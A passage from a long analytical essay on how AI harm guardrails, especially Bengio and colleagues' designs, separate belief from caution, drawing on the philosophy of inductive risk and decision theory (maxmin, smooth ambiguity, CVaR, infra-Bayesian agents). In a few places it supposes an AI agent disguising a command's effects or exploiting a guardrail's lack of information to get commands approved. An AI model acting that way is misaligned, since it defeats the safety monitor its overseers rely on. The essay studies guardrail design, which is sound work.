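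Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. He argued that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A physician deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey both want to know if a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus, but the consequences of a mistake would be very different. A scientist can serve them both only by giving a probability rather than declaring the batch safe or unsafe.

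A guardrail's predictor that reports the posterior average follows Jeffrey's recommendation, and it can report the same 6.9% to a hospital with a threshold of 0.1% and a games company with a threshold of 20%. A maximum is much less useful to people with different stakes. If the billing hypothesis had a posterior of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the average harm probability would be about 54%, but the maximum would still be 60%. A user who sees only the maximum can't tell the two cases apart or work out what the maximum would have been at another α.

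Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. This is not very convincing about belief in general, because someone can be 70% sure of something without separately concluding that 70% is the right figure. It is more convincing about a neural network that estimates a posterior nobody can calculate exactly. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat "the posterior probability of harm is below 5%" as a mathematical statement that is definitely true or false given the prior and the data. The guardrail uses the network's estimate, with a margin for error, to judge whether the statement is true. For example, if the estimate is within two percentage points of the exact posterior on 99% of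 queries, an estimate of 2.5% is good evidence that the posterior is below 5%. But someone must still decide whether 99% is good enough or whether the guardrail needs 99.9% and a wider margin, which is Rudner's question applied to errors in calculation instead of errors about the world.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends a more general form of his conclusion. Her argument depends on the form in which scientists have to report their results to policymakers. This matters for guardrails because people may want a verdict or a coarse label more than a precise number. If a guardrail can return only "low", "medium" or "high", whoever sets the boundaries decides how to classify an estimate that could fall on either side. A predictor can avoid most of this choice by passing its full estimate to the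 decision rule, which can't avoid it because it has to release or veto.

Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can instead hedge their findings until they are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by stating a range or by making the result conditional on its assumptions. For a guardrail, such a report might read: "Given these two hypotheses, equal priors and an α of 0.05, the harm probability lies between 1% and 60%." People who disagree about α can all accept this sentence, because α is one of its stated assumptions. Of the three formats, a range with its assumptions most accurately shows the user what the evidence does and doesn't settle. A maximum could include the same assumptions, but it would omit how low the risk might be.

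However, a hedged report that allows for every conceivable hypothesis may give a range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, which is true but useless. Hedging also only postpones the choice. A policymaker can think about the conditions for a week, but a guardrail may have to approve or block thousands of commands an hour. Whoever writes the rule that turns ranges into vetoes must decide in advance whether a range of 1% to 60% should block a command.

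Isaac Levi (1960), in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that this forces them to weigh practical consequences. A scientist can accept a hypothesis as true without being ready to act on it for every purpose. In Levi's view, the standards of scientific inference can also fix how seriously every scientist must take each kind of error, whatever their own values. This suggests that a field could adopt a single α for guardrails as a standard of inquiry, much as many sciences settled on a 5% significance level.

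This has some appeal for a range that researchers publish for general use, because a shared cutoff would make reports comparable and nobody could adjust it to get a convenient answer. But it fits a maximum-only guardrail badly. Levi's defence relies on a gap between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it, and this guardrail leaves almost none. It builds the plausible set to produce a figure for the veto, and the command may run a moment after it drops the billing hypothesis.

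All of these replies place values at the end of an inquiry, when someone accepts a hypothesis or reports a result. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the same problem arises much earlier. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancerous raises more false alarms, and counting them as healthy misses more cancers. These judgements are already in the data by the time anyone calculates a probability. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers had tried to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims, and how several of them noticed in the 1950s and 1960s that they could not do so completely.

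The most serious challenge to a guardrail that reports an average is that the average can contain judgements about risk that no user can see or adjust. Suppose an incident log says "some old orders missing, probably duplicates". Whether an engineer labels this as a loss of records or as harmless will affect how dangerous similar commands look in future. Reporting a range doesn't help if every hypothesis was learned from the same labels. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues ask for a prior and a dataset that serve as "purely epistemic inputs", and for most sources to enter the data as records of what somebody claimed. Under that rule the log entry would become "the engineer wrote that some orders were missing", and the predictor would have to infer what happened. This removes some of the hidden judgements, but somebody must still decide which measurements are reliable enough to enter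 as facts.

### Where three designs put the caution

Three papers by Bengio and colleagues apply caution at different points, and an invented example shows the effect. Suppose a company's policy forbids its agent to harm customers, and the agent proposes to merge accounts that look like duplicates. "Harm" could plausibly mean financial loss, exposing one customer's data to another, or locking someone out of their account. Suppose these readings have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the merger's probabilities of violating the policy under them are 2%, 10% and 30%, respectively.

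The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues treats uncertainty about what a policy means as part of the uncertainty over hypotheses. With an α of 0.05, all three readings of the policy stay in the plausible set, and the worst-case probability of harm is 30%. The caution comes from taking the maximum over this set, and α controls how many hypotheses the set includes.

Bengio and colleagues describe two versions of the guardrail in the same section of their February 2025 proposal for Scientist AI. In the first, the guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of the policy, and rejects the action if this exceeds a threshold. This probability is at least as high as for any single interpretation, and often higher. If the three violations in the example are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 38%. In the second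 version, the guardrail also raises a warning if harm is "plausible under any reasonable interpretation". This has no numerical threshold, so even the 2% risk of financial loss might trigger it, depending on what counts as plausible.

The 38% figure is an ordinary probability. The chance of violating at least one reading and the chance of violating none add up to 1, unlike the two maxima in the database example. The pessimism comes from the designers' decision to count breaking any plausible reading as breaking the policy. That decision is about norms, so more data about customers would improve the estimate but could not show that the company was right to define a violation so broadly.

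In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues keep a single posterior and apply caution afterwards. The average probability of harm under that posterior is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.2%. If the risk without the merger is 1%, merging raises the log-odds of harm by about 2.0. The guardrail withholds approval if the excess-risk trigger *a* is 1 and grants it if *a* is 3.

| Design | Figure for the merger | Where people choose how cautious to be |
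|---|---|---|
| Maximum over hypotheses (2024) | 30% | In α and the use of the maximum, then in C |
| Any plausible reading (February 2025) | About 38% | In the definition of a violation, then in the threshold |
| One posterior and a trigger (2026) | 7.2%, or a log-odds rise of 2.0 | In the trigger, *a* |

The 2026 arrangement is the easiest to audit, because the forecast and the attitude to risk are separate numbers. Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as one whose answers depend on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on any preference about the answers' consequences. A predictor that reported 30% for the merger because its designers feared lockouts would not be honest by this definition.

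The separation also discards information about how much the readings disagree. They disagree about the merger, and their posterior average is 7.2%, but the average would be the same if every reading gave 7.2%. The formal rule treats the two cases alike. Bengio and colleagues write that in safety-critical settings the system should prefer to abstain when uncertainty is large, but in the rule *a* does not depend on disagreement among hypotheses. For future work, they propose estimating the predictor's own error, which could be used to adjust the trigger. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had similarly recommended a stricter threshold when the confidence interval around a harm estimate is wide. That uncertainty comes from limited computing power, but the readings would still disagree if the calculation were perfect.

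### Caution in both directions

The 2026 paper also uses "caution" in a sense quite different from worst-case harm. It calls a predictor epistemically cautious if the predictor avoids being more confident than the posterior warrants, either that something will happen or that it won't.

The definition uses a number ρ between 0 and 1. The predictor fails on a question if its answer is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ, or if its answer is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.1, a predictor fails if it gives harm a 3% chance when the posterior is 12%, or a 97% chance when the posterior is 88%. An answer of 40% when the posterior is 12% is inaccurate but doesn't count as a failure, because 40% isn't a confident answer.

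Worst-case harm has no such symmetry. Suppose one hypothesis with a posterior of 0.02 gives an action a 97% chance of causing harm, and the remaining hypotheses give it 1%. The posterior average is about 3%, but with an α of 0.01 the worst-case figure is 97%. A designer would want that figure as a bound in a rule that must not miss dangers, but a predictor that gave it as a forecast would badly fail the test of epistemic caution. Calling both the bound and a sound forecast "cautious" makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that a well-calibrated predictor is already pessimistic about harm. In the 2026 design, any deliberate pessimism has to come from the trigger.

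Bengio and colleagues argue that failures of epistemic caution become rarer as training continues, assuming that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will face in use. Because this argument concerns how often failures occur, a predictor could still be overconfident on a few unusual questions. They acknowledge this and suggest extra conservatism where safety is at stake. Epistemic caution is also defined relative to the posterior, not the truth, so a predictor trained on misleading data can be confident and wrong while still meeting the definition.

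### Changing only the stakes

Imagining a change in how bad the harm would be, with the hypotheses and data kept the same, can help classify a setting such as α. If the designer would change the setting in response, it encodes a choice about risk. Suppose the company has a practice copy of its database, filled with invented customers, and everything known about "customers_old" is equally true of the copy. If the engineers use an α of 0.05 on the live database and 0.2 on the copy, the difference can't come from the evidence. If they keep α at 0.05 and raise C for the copy, C encodes the choice about risk.

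The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, which makes α hard to classify. Changing the stakes may change δ, because people will tolerate fewer failures when each failure does more harm, but it should not change the prior. A designer might lower α because the true hypothesis may be more complicated than expected, which is a response to uncertainty about the world, or because the database now holds hospital records, which is a response to the stakes. If the log records only "α changed from 0.05 to 0.01", readers can't tell which reason applied, so the designer ought to record the reason as well.

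The test also works on settings that look purely factual. If the designer raises the prior of the billing hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7 only because they learned that the customers are patients, the forecast now includes a choice about risk. This is worse than an openly cautious threshold, because everyone who uses the forecast relies on that choice without knowing it.

The most common way to misread the test would be to overlook that higher stakes can justify gathering more evidence. A company with hospital records might watch the access log for ninety days instead of thirty before deleting a table. If nothing reads the table in that time, and each thirty-day stretch is independent, the posterior probability of the billing hypothesis falls from 0.1 to about 0.0014. With α at 0.05, the guardrail now drops that hypothesis and allows the command. The higher stakes have led to a more permissive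 verdict, but only because the company collected more data. α and the attitude to risk it expresses are unchanged. The test therefore has to hold the data fixed and cover only the setting of α.

It may also be impossible to change the stakes without changing the evidence, because the value of data can itself be evidence about what people are likely to do. A table of bank details attracts more thieves than a list of newsletter subscribers, so the hypothesis that someone has tampered with the access log deserves a higher prior for the bank details. Likewise, an AI agent that stands to gain more from a command may have more reason to disguise the command's effects. A designer who adjusts the prior for these reasons is responding to evidence rather than expressing a preference about risk, though this could be hard to prove to an auditor.

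One objection is that the test assumes a clean division between evidence and stakes. Some philosophers hold that practical or moral stakes bear on what a person ought to believe, a view known as pragmatic or moral encroachment. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, propose extending this view to AI systems, and note that "purists" deny that anything unrelated to truth bears on what one ought to believe. If encroachment is correct, an α that varies with the stakes could still be an epistemic standard, because justifiably ruling out the billing hypothesis would take more evidence when more depends on it.

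Encroachment changes what α should be called, but it matters less for how to build the guardrail. It is most plausible for all-or-nothing beliefs, such as treating the billing hypothesis as false, and applying α is a decision of that kind. An increase in the value of the records is a less plausible reason to raise the probability of the billing hypothesis from 10% to 20%. So even someone who accepts encroachment about α has a reason to keep the posterior separate, so that people with different stakes can use it.

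Finally, the test can reveal a choice about risk but can't rule one out. A company that has used an α of 0.05 for every project would pass because its α never changes with the stakes, and Levi might see this as a proper scientific standard. But if the engineers originally picked 0.05 because 0.01 blocked too many commands, they were still making a choice about risk.

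## How do formal decision theories separate uncertainty from aversion to it?

Changing the stakes while holding the evidence fixed is an informal way to tell belief from caution. Decision theorists have tried to make the same separation precise by describing a person's choices with one quantity for what they believe and another for what they want. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that this is possible for anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the resulting formula. Such a person ranks actions by

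Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the action in that state),

where p is a probability that expresses belief and u is a utility that expresses taste.

Savage's theory can separate probability, p, from utility, u, only by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. An engineer who would be too upset by a lost database to enjoy winning $100 from a bet on that loss may bet as if she thought the loss less likely than she does. The theory also allows a person to dislike risk, through the shape of u, but not to dislike being unsure about p.

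### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices many reasonable people make that violate Savage's axioms. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet on its color pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet pays on | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
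| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both choices. The first implies that black is less likely than red, while the second implies that it is more likely, because yellow wins under either bet.

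The choices make sense if people dislike unknown chances, since each time they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and expected value doesn't explain it. According to Ellsberg, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, "without actually expecting the worst". The probability they act on therefore differs from the one they believe, much as the probability a worst-case guardrail uses differs from a forecast.

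Some people preferred the unknown chances, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable than those who avoided them. The urn example therefore shows that people respond to ambiguity, but not that caution is the right response.

### Assuming the worst

The best-known account of these choices is Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), which replaces Savage's single probability with a set of probabilities. A person calculates each action's expected utility under every probability in the set and picks the action whose lowest result is highest. If the set allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and utility equals dollars, the four bets have the values in the last column of the table. The rule then picks red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second.

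A worst-case guardrail calculates harm in the same way. In the earlier example, hypotheses A, B and C have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.40. With a plausibility cutoff α of 0.01, all three are in the set, so the worst-case harm probability is 0.40. A full maxmin rule would also calculate the worst case for withholding the action, whereas the guardrail compares the harm from acting with a fixed threshold.

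In the maxmin rule, the set of probabilities is supposed to represent belief, and taking the minimum represents the attitude to ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows only that people who obey their axioms choose *as if* they had such a set and assumed the worst. The set therefore may not be a list of what the person thinks possible.

### Two people who make the same choices

In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule that gives weight w (usually written α in economics) to the worst case and 1 − w to the best. The rule is the same as maxmin when w is 1 and uses only the best case when w is 0. The set represents belief and w represents taste, so the rule seems to separate them.

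People's choices may not reveal how uncertain they are or how averse they are to uncertainty. In an invented example, Ann thinks the urn could hold any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and she gives the worst case a weight of 0.55 and the best case 0.45. She values the bet on black at 0.55 × $0 + 0.45 × $66.67, or $30. Bob is sure that the urn holds between 27 and 33 black balls, but he always assumes the worst, which is that 27 of the 90 balls would win. He also values the bet at $30.

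For the bet on red or yellow, Ann's figure is 0.55 × $33.33 + 0.45 × $100, or $63.33. Bob assumes 33 black balls, which leaves 57 winning balls, so his figure is also $63.33. They agree on every bet about the colour of the ball because the expected value of any such bet changes linearly with the number of black balls. Ann knows much less than Bob and is much less pessimistic, but an observer couldn't tell from any series of these bets which of them is which.

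In *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) proposed deriving a set of probabilities from a person's "unambiguous" preferences, which are those that survive when both options are mixed with any third option. For example, Ann and Bob both prefer a certain $31 to the bet on black. If each option is halved and half a bet on yellow is added, the $31 becomes $15.50 plus a half-bet worth $15, or $30.50 in total. The bet on black becomes a $50 prize for black or yellow, which is worth $33.33. The preference reverses because yellow hedges against black, so the original preference for $31 was not unambiguous.

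The preferences that hold under every mixture correspond to a set of probabilities, which in this example runs from 27 to 33 black balls. The method assigns that set to both Ann and Bob because it uses only their choices, which are the same. Ann's actual belief, that there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, doesn't appear in the result. Ghirardato and Marinacci carefully call the set a behavioural representation of the ambiguity that a person "may perceive".

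An auditor who sees only which commands a guardrail vetoed has the same problem as someone watching Ann and Bob bet. The guardrail could veto many commands because it uses a wide set of hypotheses or because it applies a pessimistic rule to a narrow set, so the auditor also needs to see the posteriors and the rule. The guardrail's designers don't have this problem, because they wrote the prior, the cutoff and the decision rule themselves.

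### A smooth rule

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) keeps probabilities over the hypotheses. A person first calculates an action's expected utility under each hypothesis, using a utility function u that represents their attitude to risk. They then transform each result with a second function, φ, that represents their attitude to ambiguity, and average the transformed values, weighting each by the probability they give its hypothesis. If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks actions the same way as ordinary expected utility. The more φ curves downwards, the more the bad hypotheses count.

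In a guardrail, the posterior would supply the probabilities for the hypotheses. One standard choice of φ is exponential, with a strength that can be called κ. Rewritten for harm instead of utility, it gives

harm figure = (1/κ) × ln Σ posterior × e^(κ × harm probability).

For hypotheses A, B and C, the harm figure is 1.2% when κ is 1, 7.4% when κ is 10 and 36% when κ is 100. The figure approaches the posterior average of 1.05% as κ approaches zero, and the maximum of 40% as κ grows without limit.

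This rule has two advantages over a plausibility cutoff. First, a slight fall in a hypothesis's posterior never removes it entirely. Second, splitting hypothesis B into eight equivalent variants doesn't change the result, because their contributions add up to the original one, whereas under the cutoff rule the split could cause B to be discarded. The smooth rule's figure also depends on how much the hypotheses disagree. If the harm probability were 1.05% under all three, the figure would be 1.05% for every κ.

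The smooth figure isn't an upper bound on the harm probability, so a designer who switches to the smooth rule gives up the guarantee that was the main reason for using the worst case. If hypothesis C is true, for example, the harm probability is 40%, but a guardrail with a κ of 10 would report 7.4%.

We can separate φ from a person's probabilities over hypotheses by observing their choices only if we can also observe their bets on which hypothesis is true. Bets about an urn are easy to settle, since someone can count the balls afterwards. In the database example, an engineer could settle a bet about the billing program by reading its code. But nobody could settle a bet on whether H means actual harm or recorded harm before the recording fails, because the two agree until then.

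| Rule | Belief | Attitude to ambiguity | Can choices separate them? | Harm figure for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | One probability | None | Belief and taste, if outcomes have the same value in every state | 1.05% |
| Maxmin | A set | Taking the minimum | No, the set may reflect both | 40% |
| Hurwicz | A set | The weight w | Not in general | 28% at w = 0.7 |
| Smooth | Probabilities over hypotheses | The curve φ | With bets on the hypotheses themselves | 7.4% at κ = 10 |

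### When a worst case equals a tail average

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner and colleagues listed conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. One is that merging two portfolios should never increase their total risk. They proved that any measure meeting all their conditions equals the highest expected loss over some set of probabilities. A bank that adopts such a measure solely because it dislikes large losses is therefore still calculating a worst case over a set of probabilities.

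The most common example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the highest expected loss that can be reached by reweighting the original probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/τ.

Suppose the reweighting can multiply the posterior of each hypothesis, A, B and C, by at most 10. The harm probability is highest when C gets its maximum weight, 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and B gets the remaining 0.8, which is also its maximum. A then gets no weight, and the harm probability is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.096.

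Now take the worst 10% of the original posterior mass instead. It consists of all of C (0.02) and all of B (0.08). Their products of posterior and harm probability add up to 0.0096, and dividing by 0.10 gives 0.096 again. The two calculations agree because both start with the most harmful hypothesis and work down. Other limits give other figures:

| Largest multiple allowed | Share of posterior mass averaged | Weights on A, B, C | Harm figure |
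|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.0105 |
| 2 | Worst 50% | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 10 | Worst 10% | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.096 |
| 50 | Worst 2% | 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

The identity means that two designers can build the same guardrail for different reasons. One trusts the posterior completely but cares most about the worst tenth of it. The other thinks the right weight for any hypothesis could be anything from zero to ten times its posterior, and guards against the most harmful combination of weights. They will calculate the same figure for every action and veto the same actions. The fact that a guardrail maximises over a set is therefore no evidence that its caution comes from uncertainty rather than from an attitude to risk.

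The identity can hold even when the reweighted probabilities aren't believable. The reweighting that produces 0.096 gives A a probability of zero, although the data favour A over the other two hypotheses combined. Reweighting also can't restore a hypothesis whose posterior is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Löhr and colleagues make a related point about their own method. They note that the set behind CVaR contains reweightings of losses already in the data, whereas a set of plausible models contains different accounts of where the data came from. A designer who is worried that the model may be wrong needs the second set, and averaging over a worse tail doesn't provide it.

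The calculation above averages over the worst *hypotheses*, whereas an ordinary CVaR averages over the worst *outcomes*. A yes-or-no harm event has only two outcomes. Harm has a posterior-average probability of 0.0105, so all of it falls within the worst tenth of outcomes and makes up 10.5% of that tenth. The figure would be the same if hypotheses A, B and C all put the probability of harm at 1.05%. Vetoing when this figure exceeds the veto threshold is equivalent to vetoing when the average probability exceeds a tenth of that threshold. For a single yes-or-no harm, aversion to bad outcomes therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold, while a tail average over hypotheses also responds to how much they disagree.

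### Separate settings for models and outcomes

Löhr and colleagues built a learning system with a separate parameter for each kind of caution. A plausibility cutoff determines which probability models stay in the set, based on how well each explains the data compared with the best one. The tail share τ sets how much weight bad outcomes get. Setting the cutoff to 1 leaves only the best-fitting model, and setting τ to 1 makes the system use average losses, so a designer can switch off either kind of caution and keep the other.

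In one of their tests, a simulated car has to reach a goal on a grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. After penalties for crashes and steps, the average score is 20.4 for the short route and 14 for the detour. Each car plans its route from a fixed dataset with 1 to 50 observations of each hazardous cell.

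A car that maximised average reward under the best-fitting model crashed in about 27% of drives. A second car used the same model but optimised only for the worst tenth of outcomes. It still drove into the hazard when the data contained no crashes, because its model gave a crash zero probability. A third car optimised for the worst tenth of outcomes using a set of plausible models, and never crashed.

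The third car at first avoided the hazard because it was uncertain about the model. After one crash-free observation, its set allowed a crash probability of up to 85% per cell, and after eight, up to 21%. With plenty of data, the car knows the crash risk well but still rejects the route under its tail rule, because 27% of drives crash and the worst tenth are therefore all crashes. Even perfect knowledge wouldn't change this choice, which lowers its average reward by 6.4 points per drive. Whether that is too cautious depends on whether the reward of −8 for a crash already reflects how bad a crash is.

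The perfect record also depends on the plausibility cutoff, which was 0.15 in this test. Löhr and colleagues used 0.95 in another. At 0.95, eight crash-free observations of each hazardous cell would put the upper bound at about 0.6% per cell, and the third car would take the short route. Separate parameters make the caution easier to see, but someone still has to choose their values.

The test with a cutoff of 0.95 simulates a hospital deciding whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one to intensive care carries a loss of 8. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the training data include only about 6 of the 120 such cases. Compared with a model that minimised average loss, the combined method reduced the average loss in the worst tail from 10.2 to 6.7 but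 raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the tail rule to a single model also reduced the worst losses, but with about three times the average loss, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

The gap narrowed when the training data included 30 of the unusual cases instead of 6. The cost-minimising model's tail cost fell to 7.4, and another method, which builds its set from ten neural networks, did slightly better than the new one (6.36 against 6.49). Modelling uncertainty helped most when data on the dangerous cases were scarce, as they would be for a guardrail against rare harms. But both tasks are small simulations with known costs, so the results give little indication of how wide the sets would be for an AI agent's commands.

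### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory of infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. Such an agent can average over the hypotheses it assigns probabilities to and take the worst case over the rest. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working version for simple repeated choices (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

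In one test, the agent chooses between two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some pick the first arm. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm. The test therefore shows that the worst-case rule can work without a prior, but not that it outperforms a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior.

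A second test is closer to a guardrail's problem. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over the two kinds of world. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows everything about the world. The Bayesian agents in the results below always pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

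| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior is right. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's. The Bayesian agent's rare disasters don't make up for this, because even the maximum regret of 960 in every risky world would add less than 10 to its average regret.

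The comparison also leaves out Bayesian agents with intermediate priors. The reported regrets imply that, in the risky world, each pull of the trapped arm has about a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which is an average loss of 10. That arm is otherwise better by only 0.4 per pull, so a Bayesian agent that knew this would avoid it after giving the risky world a probability above 4%. A prior of 5% might have been enough to match the infra-Bayesian agent's caution, but Aryal and colleagues tested only 1% and 99%. When catastrophes are this severe, agents that average over hypotheses already choose very cautiously unless their prior almost rules the catastrophes out.

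### Turning down a certain gain

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that no rule for acting on a set of probabilities is satisfactory. He imagined two bets on a hypothesis, offered one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain.

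Suppose a person's probabilities for the hypothesis range from 0.1 to 0.8. Maxmin values each bet at its worst-case probability, so the first is worth −$5 (at 0.8) and the second −$7.50 (at 0.1). If she judges each bet alone, she declines both and misses the $5 from taking both. Somebody with a single probability would never decline both, because the expected values of the two bets always add up to $5, so at least one must be positive.

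A maxmin reasoner who plans ahead can avoid the mistake. She knows that the two bets together guarantee $5, so she accepts both. Elga's example is therefore less damaging to maxmin as a rule for whole plans than as a rule for single bets. But a guardrail that checks one command at a time applies maxmin to each command separately. It could veto two commands whose risks cancel out, because each looks dangerous under a different hypothesis.

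### Refusing free information

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein objected in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009) that ambiguity-averse people may avoid information and let irrelevant sunk costs affect their choices. The urn illustrates the first problem. A maxmin reasoner holds the bet on black or yellow, which she values at $67. After the draw, someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow and then let her swap to red or yellow. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not yellow and she updates every probability in her set by Bayes' rule, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1. She therefore swaps, and her overall plan pays the same as a bet on red or yellow, which she valued at only $33 before the draw. If she foresees this, she will pay up to $33 to avoid being told. A person with a single probability would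 never pay to avoid free information, because she could always carry out her original plan.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that a person who foresees changing her mind may reasonably give up information to commit herself to a plan. Giving up information would still be an awkward property in a guardrail, which is supposed to improve as people learn more.

The infra-Bayesian update rule avoids the swap. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent keeps counting what its plan would have earned there. After hearing "not yellow", the person would still count each bet's payoff on yellow. The bet on black or yellow is worth $67 however many black balls there are, while the bet on red or yellow may be worth as little as $33, so she keeps her bet. But a prize she can no longer win affects her decision. If yellow had paid nothing under either bet, she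 would have chosen red over black after the same news, even though her remaining options would be identical.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggested an explanation for the urn choices. Other people can often manipulate the odds in ordinary life, so people are sensibly wary of bets they know little about, and they carry this habit over to an experimenter's urn, where it doesn't apply. The habit might apply in a guardrail, since an AI agent under pressure to get its commands approved may propose a command precisely because the guardrail has little information about it. This is a good reason for suspicion, but a designer could also respond by giving more prior weight to hypotheses on which the agent is exploiting that lack of information, which would raise the posterior-average harm without any aversion to ambiguity.

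### Is a set of probabilities ever the right belief?

Some philosophers defend using sets of probabilities to represent weak evidence. James Joyce argued in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that when evidence is unspecific, assigning a single precise probability goes beyond what the evidence supports. For example, a person may assign heads a probability of one half both for a coin they have tested thousands of times and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, although they know much more about the first.

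Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference appears when new evidence comes in. One more head barely changes the estimate for the tested coin, but it raises the estimate for the unknown coin from 1/2 to 2/3 if every bias was equally probable at first. This answers the complaint about the two coins, but it doesn't explain why every bias should have been equally probable. The 2026 guardrail design has a similar difficulty, because its proposed prior falls with the length of a hypothesis, and the length depends on the language it is written in. If nobody has a reason to prefer one language, calculating the posterior under several would show how much the result depends on the choice.

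A decision-maker can accept a set of probabilities without assuming the worst. A more permissive rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. With a veto threshold of 10%, releasing the action is best under hypotheses A and B and vetoing it is best under C, so both options stay open and the guardrail could pass the decision to an administrator. Benavoli and colleagues give a reason to allow such incomplete preferences in AI systems that learn from people. They prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the system, because she may choose differently the next time. Forcing every difficult case in a log into "approve" or "veto" could mislead a guardrail in the same way.

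The best argument for using the worst case may therefore rest on the guarantee it provides rather than on belief. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, consider someone who can't check a statistical analysis and must either follow its recommendation or take a safe default. The analyst supplies an upper limit on the loss that holds with a chosen probability. They prove that for any such limit, taking the worst case over some confidence set gives one at least as good. If losses run from 0 to 1, the default has a loss of 0.10, and the limit fails at most 1% of the time, someone who follows the recommendation only when the limit is at most 0.10 has an expected loss of at most 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.109.

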